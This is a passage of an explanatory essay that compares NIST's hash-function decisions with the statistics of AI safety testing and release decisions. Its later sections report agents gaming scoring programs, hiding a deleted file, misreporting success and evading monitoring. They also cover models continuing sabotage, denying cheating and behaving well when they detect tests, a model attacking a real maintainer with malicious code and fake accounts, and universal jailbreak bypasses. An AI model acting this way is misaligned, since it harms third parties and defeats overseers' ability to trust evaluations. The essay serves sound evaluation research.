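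That judgement fits SHA3-256 better than SHA3-512. Keccak's scrambling function works on 1,600 bits at a time, but only some of those bits take in the message, and a longer digest leaves fewer of them. Each call absorbs 1,088 bits of message for a 256-bit digest and 576 bits for a 512-bit one. SHA3-256 thus absorbs 1.9 times as much per call, and SHA3-512 takes 1.9 times as long on both processors. SHA3-512 is slower because it had to meet a published requirement, the 2^512 preimage target that Bernstein called useless, and not because NIST was nervous.

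### SHA-3 beside its rivals

In *SHA-3 to Be Announced* (2012), published about a week before the decision, Schneier hoped NIST would choose no winner. He had co-designed Skein, one of the five finalists, and thought any of them would be acceptable. But SHA-512 still looked secure, and none of the finalists was faster or smaller by orders of magnitude. He planned to recommend that most people stay with SHA-512 for a while. When NIST chose Keccak, he called it a fine choice and was glad it was nothing like SHA-2. In *Keccak is SHA-3* (2012), he explained that he had wanted "no award" mostly because too many options make a bad standard.

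NIST's policy, which a reader quoted under Schneier's post, was that it saw no need and had no plan to move applications from SHA-2 to SHA-3. SHA-2 was sound, familiar and often faster, so most people had little reason to change. SHA-3 did find some important uses. Ethereum and other blockchains rely on Keccak, and ML-KEM, NIST's standardized version of the post-quantum encryption scheme Kyber, uses SHA-3 functions internally.

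People who wanted speed could soon get it elsewhere. NIST had kept BLAKE, and in 2012, within about two years of the refusal, a team that included one of its designers, Jean-Philippe Aumasson, released a faster version called BLAKE2. Its 512-bit form, BLAKE2b, takes 3.38 cycles per byte on the 2011 processor and 3.08 on the 2013 one, so it is at least as fast as Blue Midnight Wish. The designers saved some of the time by cutting rounds, from 14 to 10 in the 256-bit form. BLAKE3, released several years later, has only seven rounds and takes 2.06 cycles per byte on the older processor. But NIST has standardized neither, so organizations that must use NIST's algorithms could not benefit.

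Keccak's designers later recovered much of its speed with KangarooTwelve, one of the 12-round functions in RFC 9861. It takes 4.73 cycles per byte on the 2011 processor, compared with 11.79 for SHA3-256. Part of the gain comes from a lower security target, but most comes from halving the number of rounds. SHAKE128, a SHA-3 function with the same target but 24 rounds, takes 9.70.

### The argument that margins are too large

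Aumasson (2019) argues in *Too Much Crypto* that standards often contain more rounds than the evidence justifies. He accepts that designers need a generous margin when few people have studied their algorithm. Analysts then spend decades attacking it, usually with diminishing returns, but nobody lowers the number of rounds to match what they have learned. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, so users are left with slower algorithms because of doubts that have largely gone.

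Aumasson thinks many published attacks should not count for much. An attack that takes 2^230 steps is as impossible to carry out as one that takes 2^256, and he considers it meaningless to compare attacks that take more than about 2^150 steps. He regards an attack on a reduced version as a failed attack on the full one, and usually as good news, because it shows that capable people tried. For the same reason, he thinks the worst case is an algorithm on which nobody has published an attack, which agrees with NIST's suspicion of Fugue. But his argument is about designs that people have studied for many years, so it gives little support to the view that NIST should have kept the candidates it rejected.

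He proposed 9 rounds for AES-128 instead of 10, 8 for BLAKE2b instead of 12, 8 for the cipher ChaCha instead of 20, and 10 for SHA-3 instead of 24. In *6 years after too much crypto* (2025), he puts the speedup at a factor of 2.5 for ChaCha and 2.4 for SHA-3. He calls Keccak the saddest case, because its designers added six rounds in response to an attack that no one could ever run, which increased its running time by about a third.

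Schneier had recommended the opposite in 2009, in a passage that Aumasson quotes. He wrote that if analysts can break *n* rounds of a cipher, its designers should use two or three times *n*, and he suggested 16 rounds for AES-128. Applied to current results, his rule does not always favour more rounds. The best practical collisions on Keccak reach six rounds, so the rule calls for 12 to 18. KangarooTwelve falls within that range, and SHA-3 exceeds it. Seven rounds of AES and ChaCha have been broken, so each should have 14 to 21, which makes ChaCha's 20 about right and Aumasson's 8 far too few.

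Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, also considers eight rounds too risky, and the record since 2019 gives him some support. In six years, the best attack on seven rounds has gone from 2^238 steps to 2^148, and an attack that needs more computation reaches seven and a half. Aumasson still says his proposal has passed the test of time, because nobody has published an attack on eight rounds and the attack on seven needs 2^126 blocks of data. But an eight-round standard would now have a margin of only half a round. His case is much stronger for SHA-3, where practical attacks on the standard versions have not advanced beyond five rounds, half of the ten he proposes.

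Aumasson wrote his review in November 2025, before AI systems produced the new attacks of 2026. None of the published attacks reaches the number of rounds he proposed. The improved attack on AES covers seven rounds, and he proposed nine. But spare rounds become more valuable if AI systems quickly get better at finding attacks, and Aumasson concedes that removing one round from AES would bring no meaningful gain because AES is already so fast in hardware.

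### When slowness weakens security

Bernstein points out that an algorithm that demands too much computation can cause a security failure if people respond by using something weaker or nothing at all. His example is Android. From 2015 Google required phones to encrypt their storage but exempted those on which AES was too slow. On the ARM Cortex-A7, a processor in many cheap phones, AES decrypted only 20 megabytes per second. In 2019 Google began to turn on encryption for such phones with Adiantum, a cipher built on a 12-round version of ChaCha, which decrypted 112 megabytes per second. These users got encryption with a smaller security margin where they previously had none.

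Something similar could have happened with hash functions. MD5 and SHA-1 stayed in use long after Wang's attacks partly because they were fast. They take 5.38 and 4.93 cycles per byte on the 2011 processor, and switching a program from either to SHA-256 or SHA3-256 would more than double its hashing time. Switching to Blue Midnight Wish would have reduced that time. NIST's refusal therefore removed one possible incentive to abandon broken algorithms, at least until BLAKE2 provided another.

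But complaints about speed are not always justified, and Bernstein is sceptical of them too. In 2021 the operators of the internet's root name servers, which help computers find web addresses, said they would not encrypt queries for now, mainly because of performance. Bernstein calculated that the encryption would take less than 6% of an average server's processing time, even on a cheap chip from 2015. He also admits that, as someone who makes software faster for a living, he has an incentive to exaggerate how much speed matters. Slowness should count as a security problem only when there is evidence that people would go without protection because of it, as there was for the Android phones.

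### A rule for weighing speed against doubt

Suppose an agency must choose between a fast design, A, and a slower one, B. Let *pA* and *pB* be the chances that somebody breaks each design during its service life, *L* the loss if that happens, and *G* the value of A's extra speed. Choosing A brings an expected loss of *pA* × *L*. Choosing B brings an expected loss of *pB* × *L* and also gives up *G*. The agency should therefore refuse A when

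(*pA* − *pB*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose, using invented figures, that A has a 5% chance of being broken and B a 1% chance, that a break would cost $10 billion, and that the extra speed is worth $200 million. The left side is 4% of $10 billion, or $400 million, so the agency should refuse A even though it will probably never be broken. The decision changes if *pA* falls below 3%, if *L* falls below $5 billion or if *G* rises above $400 million. It also changes if B is less safe than it looked. With *pB* at 4%, refusing A avoids an expected loss of only $100 million and gives up speed worth $200 million.

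More study can reverse the decision as well. Suppose another year of attacks on both designs had a 60% chance of exposing any flaw that existed in either, and found none. The odds formula would lower *pA* to about 2.1% and *pB* to 0.4%. Refusing A would then avoid an expected loss of about $166 million, and the agency should accept A. If the extra year had only a 10% chance of exposing a flaw and found none, refusing A would still avoid an expected loss of about $362 million, and the agency should refuse it. NIST's belief that another year would not settle the question of CubeHash's symmetries was therefore a good reason not to wait.

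*G* is the easiest term to estimate for a hash function. Blue Midnight Wish saves about 2.4 cycles per byte compared with BLAKE. If an hour on one core of the 2011 processor costs five cents, that saves about $11 for every petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. Saving $200 million would take almost 19 million petabytes. This estimate omits waiting time and battery life, which can matter more than the electricity. It also omits Bernstein's point that a slower design could lead some people to keep using MD5. If it would, the expected harm to them belongs in *G* too. In the example, $250 million of such harm would raise *G* to $450 million and make A the better choice.

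*L* depends heavily on how much warning people get. Careful users of SHA-1 had twelve years to replace it before the first collision, whereas the attack that broke SIKE was practical from the start. A flaw that first appears as a slight improvement on brute force will usually do much less damage than one that first appears as a working program.

All these terms meant that NIST lost little by refusing a candidate in 2010. It had five other candidates that it later judged acceptable, and two of them were nearly as fast as Shabal. SHA-2 was still sound, so people still had a secure hash function during the rest of the competition and after it. If the only alternative had been SHA-1, which analysts had already broken in theory, *pB* would have been close to 100% and *pA* − *pB* would have been negative. Under the rule, NIST would then have accepted Blue Midnight Wish despite the same doubts about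 it.

### Other ways to pay for doubt

The simplest alternative to rejecting a doubtful design is to add rounds, which works if the design is fast and the attacks get harder with each round. Chang and colleagues thought Skein was fast enough to add rounds if it needed them, whereas Grøstl and JH, which had smaller security margins, were probably already too slow. Blue Midnight Wish could have done twice as much work per byte and still been slightly faster than SHA-512 on the 2011 processor. But it had no round count to raise, and one of the distinguishers on Shabal works at any setting, so neither design could easily have given up speed for more security.

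NIST responded to doubts about SHA-2 mainly by standardizing SHA-3, a backup with a different design, and it later added HQC to its post-quantum standards as a backup for Kyber. If SHA-2 and SHA-3 each have a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. An unused backup takes few resources to run, but it doesn't protect anyone until they switch to it. Software has to support both algorithms well before the first one fails, and the extra choices add the complexity that Schneier disliked.

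Running two schemes together protects users from the start, because an attacker has to break both. For hash functions, a program could keep two digests of each message, so a forger would need a collision in both at once. Blue Midnight Wish and SHA-512 together take 11.80 cycles per byte on the 2011 processor, almost exactly as long as SHA3-256 alone. But the combination gives up the speed that made Blue Midnight Wish attractive and doubles the length of the digest.

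The method is better suited to encrypting web connections, because the two sides need to agree on a secret key only once per session. Many connections already derive that key from both ML-KEM and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older method that a large quantum computer would break. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, was considering a proposal to allow ML-KEM alone. Bernstein, who opposed it, described the dispute in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) on the cr.yp.to blog.

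A supporter of the proposal, whom Bernstein quotes, did not think the risk of ML-KEM was severe, for two reasons. No known attack exploited the extra algebraic structure in ML-KEM's lattices to do better than general lattice attacks. There was also a proof, though only for sufficiently large versions, that breaking a typical instance of the underlying problem is as hard as solving the hardest instances of a related one.

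Bernstein objects to the first reason that a lack of known attacks does not protect anyone from unknown ones, which is close to the nervous criterion. He adds that general attacks on lattices keep improving, with two new speedups in late 2025, and that a paper from February 2026 does save a few bits of work by exploiting the structure. As for the proof, nobody has established such a result for lattices as small as ML-KEM's, which have at most 1,024 dimensions. His most practical argument is that most libraries that implement ML-KEM have had to fix a flaw that leaked secrets through the time a computation took. The flaw was in the software, so confidence in the mathematics would not have prevented it.

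Someone who prefers ML-KEM alone can reply that a second scheme adds code, which can have its own flaws, and that engineers will have to remove the elliptic curves eventually. Events since June have strengthened this argument somewhat. Anthropic's AI search found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers, and unconfirmed reports suggest that the weaknesses announced in December affect elliptic curves. The combination fails only if both schemes fail. If ML-KEM has a 5% chance of failing and the curves have an independent 20% chance, the combination has a 1% chance. If the curves' chance rises to 80%, the combination's rises to 4%, which is only slightly better than ML-KEM alone.

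Keeping the elliptic curves is still better, though, and the extra protection takes little computation or data. Bernstein reports that one operation on a common elliptic curve takes about 95,000 processor cycles, or about 32 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. The key adds 32 bytes to a message. By the expected-cost rule, even one percentage point of extra safety is worth that much on most connections, so the case for dropping the curves has to be based on the work of maintaining the code.

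## What a clean test result shows about an AI system

Most AI systems in use have known failures. Developers routinely release systems that testers have already made misbehave, and people still find them worth using, whereas one practical collision is enough to retire a hash function. A clean record for an AI system therefore covers only one kind of failure, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon, and provides very little evidence about other kinds.

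Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how common failures are. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) cheat on ordinary work, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. All 20 models cheated in at least one run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. At the high end, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж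 конкуренти* (2026) lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

Agents also fail outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

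Even a clean record for one kind of harm depends on the situation in which testers looked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four leading AI models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. In a later round with newer models, AISI also tested whether a model would continue an act of sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

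### Zero failures in *n* trials

Suppose testers send a model 520 requests for some kind of harmful help, and it refuses them all. If the model gives harmful help on a fraction *p* of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^520. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 0.5%, so the result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the same test 59% of the time.

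Statisticians usually summarize such a result as an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* requests would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. It is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article on interpreting medical studies that observe no bad outcomes. For 520 requests, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would fail about 5,700 times.

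The bound means that a model that fails more often than once in 174 would have passed the test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this model has a 95% chance of being safer than that. Calculating the probability that the model is safe also requires a starting estimate, as in the odds formula for hash functions.

### Kaur's calculation

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how far a clean run should move such an estimate. She compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at an unacceptable rate *pu* or at a lower, acceptable rate *ps*. The likelihood ratio of a clean run of *n* prompts is then

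[(1 − *pu*)/(1 − *ps*)]^*n*

This has the same form as the formula for a search with false alarms, because even the acceptable model sometimes fails. With 520 prompts, a *pu* of 0.1% and a *ps* of 0.05%, the unacceptable model passes 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1%. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought there was a one in three chance that the model was unacceptable should lower that only to 28% after the model passes.

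The clean run is weak evidence partly because few tests could distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails once in 2,000. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59 and the estimate would fall to 23%, still a modest change.

Clean runs are much better evidence about common failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on the same 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.073, and the estimate falls from one in three to about 3.5%. Even a run with one failure would count in the model's favour, since one would expect about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. This reasoning is correct for failures that matter only because of how often they happen. But if the question is whether a model can produce working instructions for a weapon at all, one reproduced case nearly settles it, as Kaur points out, and a clean run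 barely affects the answer.

A tester can also rearrange her formula to find how many prompts are needed. The table gives her figures. In every row except the second, which needs no comparison, she again compares the failure rate with a rate half as high.

| What a clean run achieves | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
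| Would happen less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The bottom row would suit a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one.

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. A clean run of that length cannot halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, which is ln 2 divided by half of 100,000. This boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000 if the odds have to fall tenfold, and drops to 0.7 in 100,000 if the alternative is a model that never fails. The 100,000-prompt limit is a guess about budgets, and automated testing may raise it. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger lies below the boundary, because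 nobody has good figures for how often models give dangerous help with, say, biological weapons.

She then compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items each. By the 5% standard, seven of the eight are long enough for a clean run to be convincing evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but none is long enough for 0.1%. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The eight suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting it.

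Kaur puts the shortfall for rare harms at three orders of magnitude, which is somewhat too high for the largest suite. According to her table, that suite would have to be between 66 and 439 times longer for a failure rate of one in 100,000. But it consists of multiple-choice questions, and the smallest suite uses harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. As she acknowledges, neither measures how often a model gives harmful help, so the audit may make current practice look better than it is.

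### Large tests and discriminating tests

A test suite can provide less evidence than its number of prompts suggests. Many suites contain families of prompts that reword one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

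Skilled red teaming can provide much stronger evidence than its number of prompts suggests. The strength of a clean result depends on how often the procedure makes an unsafe model fail compared with an acceptable one. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team can't break the model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If each prompt on a fixed list had a 0.1% chance of making an unsafe model fail and a 0.05% chance of making an acceptable one fail, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much.

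If the same team broke acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Five such failures by separate teams would divide them by 7.6, still less than one failure by the more discriminating team would. A red team's high success rate against bad models is therefore a poor reason to trust it unless the team also fails against good ones. Kaur invented these percentages as illustrations, and real ones are scarce. She also warns against counting every message an expert sends as a separate trial. Each message depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the whole campaign is one trial.

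Testers can measure how often a procedure catches unsafe models by trying it on models they know to be unsafe, much as Fluri and colleagues did with broken ciphers. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results.

Anthropic could use real incidents for such a check. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A fourth case was among transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would also find all four one time in sixteen. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the four successes support a detection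 probability of at least 47%. That bound may be too high, because the searchers already knew what these incidents looked like.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) considered aircraft control software, whose target can be less than one failure in a billion hours. Supporting such a claim by testing alone takes about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without a failure. They also showed that someone who knows only that a program has run for a time *t* without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another *t*.

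The same holds for an AI system if one starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After 10,000 clean trials, there is about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean, and about a 1% chance that the next million will be. Someone can be more confident if they have a good reason to think that failure is impossible, but that reason has to come from outside the test. Testers of AI can run many copies at once, so they can collect a billion hours of testing much faster than testers of aircraft can. But a new version of the model may behave differently, and then much of the old record no longer applies.

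Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a more general objection. Even a simple program can take more paths than anyone could test, so testers have to infer its reliability from a sample. The inference depends on an assumption about how errors are distributed among the untested paths, and the sample cannot confirm that assumption. They argue that, for the same reason, no one can guarantee that a language model will behave well on all future requests. Like Herley's argument about security, theirs does not rule out estimates, and some samples allow much better estimates than others.

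In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful response, even if it produced none in the test. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate to a much larger number. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. If the trend continues, a million queries will include one with about a one-in-ten chance. Researchers can therefore use a test that may well have produced no failures to predict failures after release.

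In experiments, the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemicals. The method resembles cryptographers' use of attacks on reduced rounds. It has a similar weakness, because the trend can break if people start asking kinds of questions that were not in the sample.

### Tests that differ from real use

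All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Without some assumption connecting test prompts to real use, a clean test result cannot put an upper limit on how often the system will fail in real use. However, testers intend the prompts to resemble attacks rather than ordinary questions, and Kaur notes that there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

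The numbers red teams report can also measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only when evaluators specify the attackers' goals, their resources and what counts as success. A rate based on one attempt per request is not comparable with a rate that counts a success if any of fifty attempts works. The paper likens comparing them to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. A clean result needs the same details, since "no successful attacks" may mean that each attacker had one try.

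A model can give inaccurate answers about its own behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested in July 2026 cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator who relied on the models' answers would have recorded mostly clean results.

### The AISI incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent had acted without permission against real people or organizations on the internet. Nine of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to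 a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

The conditions were more permissive than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The incident is therefore evidence about the model's tendencies more than about the product customers use. A small test could have missed those tendencies. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and at that rate a test of ten runs would come out clean almost one time in ten.

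Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated replies from the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They supplied up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person not involved in the exercise. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued to attack in every run they observed, even with all sixteen. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

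A question-based test would thus have given Mythos 5 a fairly good result in the same situation where it was attacking somebody. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

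Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the most common explanation they found in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
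| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

If each challenge counts as a single trial, the rule of three gives both models with a clean record an upper bound of about 3% on the attack rate. But Opus 5.5's zero deserves more trust than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, and it did attack in the replay of the original incident, where much of the preparation was already done, so its zero depends on how difficult these particular challenges were. Opus 5.5 did not attack in either experiment, and the grounds it gave in its reasoning were usually the right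 ones.

### Models that recognise tests

Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The possibility of a test came up far more often in the written reasoning of newer Anthropic models than in that of Mythos 5, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training.

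A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a model is unsafe, and that an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of real runs while an acceptable model never does. If the unsafe model cannot recognise tests, it will pass 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time, so a clean record should lower the estimated chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.3%. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 1% of test runs and passes all 50 about 61% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to 23%. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the estimate should stay at one in three, however many tests are run.

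Testers can try to measure whether a model recognises a test by reading its reasoning or by asking it afterwards what it thought the exercise was for. Both methods rely on the model's own words. When the researchers asked Mythos 5, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time, although it had rarely mentioned the possibility while working. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would otherwise have misbehaved, because a model that is safe everywhere might also notice that it is being tested.

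Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed that nobody could be harmed, and it might have behaved better on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend, with good reason, treating such attacks as important evidence of a failure. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had made the same kind of statement about real people, and a model that can convince itself that its victims are simulated is also dangerous outside a simulation.

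In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

### Attackers who learn

The formula for *n* independent trials fits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker learns from each refusal, keeps whatever works, and can pass it on. The most serious result is a universal bypass, a single method that defeats a safeguard on a range of forbidden requests. Once someone has one, the average failure rate across earlier attempts no longer predicts what that person can do.

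Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a clean result can look before and after a wider trial. These filters screen what users type and what the model writes, and Anthropic trained them using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty programme in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a version of Claude protected by a prototype of these filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method, but nobody succeeded.

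The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. This time 339 people took part and spent a total of about 3,700 hours, by estimate. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal bypass and another with a nearly universal one.

The two results are roughly consistent. By the rule of three, finding no bypass in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours, and the public trial's rate of one per 3,700 hours falls below that. At the public rate, a 3,000-hour search would find no bypass about 44% of the time, so the private result would have been unsurprising even if the filters had been as weak as the public version. Because Anthropic changed the filters between the trials, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the new version, the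 new participants or luck. Hours are also a crude measure of effort, since one expert may achieve more in a day than a hundred beginners.

Anthropic has since redesigned the filters. In January 2026 it reported that the new version refused only about 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic, and that about 1,700 hours of red teaming had produced no universal bypass. Taken alone, this was weaker evidence than the private bounty had provided, because the search was shorter and the upper bound on the rate of bypasses was about one per 570 hours. The next month, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal bypasses against "the best defended systems". As with ciphers, hours of failed human attempts are a poor guide to what such a program will find. By July, Bengio and colleagues had written that developers were distributing models with expert-level biological and chemical abilities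 under safeguards that people could consistently get around.

Defences still matter, and some are much better than others. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, attackers broke the weakest of 24 models in 11.4% of attempts and the strongest, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made about 230 of them would have an even chance of breaking the strongest model at least once. An attacker who learned from failed attempts would probably need fewer.

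## AI release decisions made under doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times treated an AI model as dangerous before anyone had shown that it was. They usually released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. NIST could not do this, because nobody can put a filter in front of a published hash function.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and all of Anthropic's earlier models had been at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be well short of that ability.

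Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need level 3. It had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did, so it applied level 3 as a precaution. Under the company's own policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say. Anthropic released Opus 4 under level 3 and a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under level 2.

The restrictions on Opus 4 were narrow. Anthropic screened conversations with filters aimed at long, step-by-step help with weapons rather than single facts such as the formula for sarin. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, against theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that a thief would take a long time to copy such a large file.

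Anthropic also said that it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This partly answers Herley's complaint that security measures only accumulate. However, Anthropic's announcement, like NIST's report on CubeHash, did not specify what results would be good enough.

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI's rules reserve the label "High capability" in biology for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but chose to treat it as High.

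The evidence was mixed. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it might compress days of research into minutes, but they also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. On ten questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It scored below the median expert on a test of correcting laboratory protocols. These results do not show whether a novice could succeed, and the experiment that would show this cannot be run ethically.

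OpenAI argued mainly that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better, so a model would eventually cross it even if no single improvement looked large enough to matter. This is a good argument, because a developer who waits for a noticeably large step may never see one, but it does not show that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed the threshold.

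At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with safeguards that included training it to refuse requests that might help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without such measures. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, again without definitive evidence.

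### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

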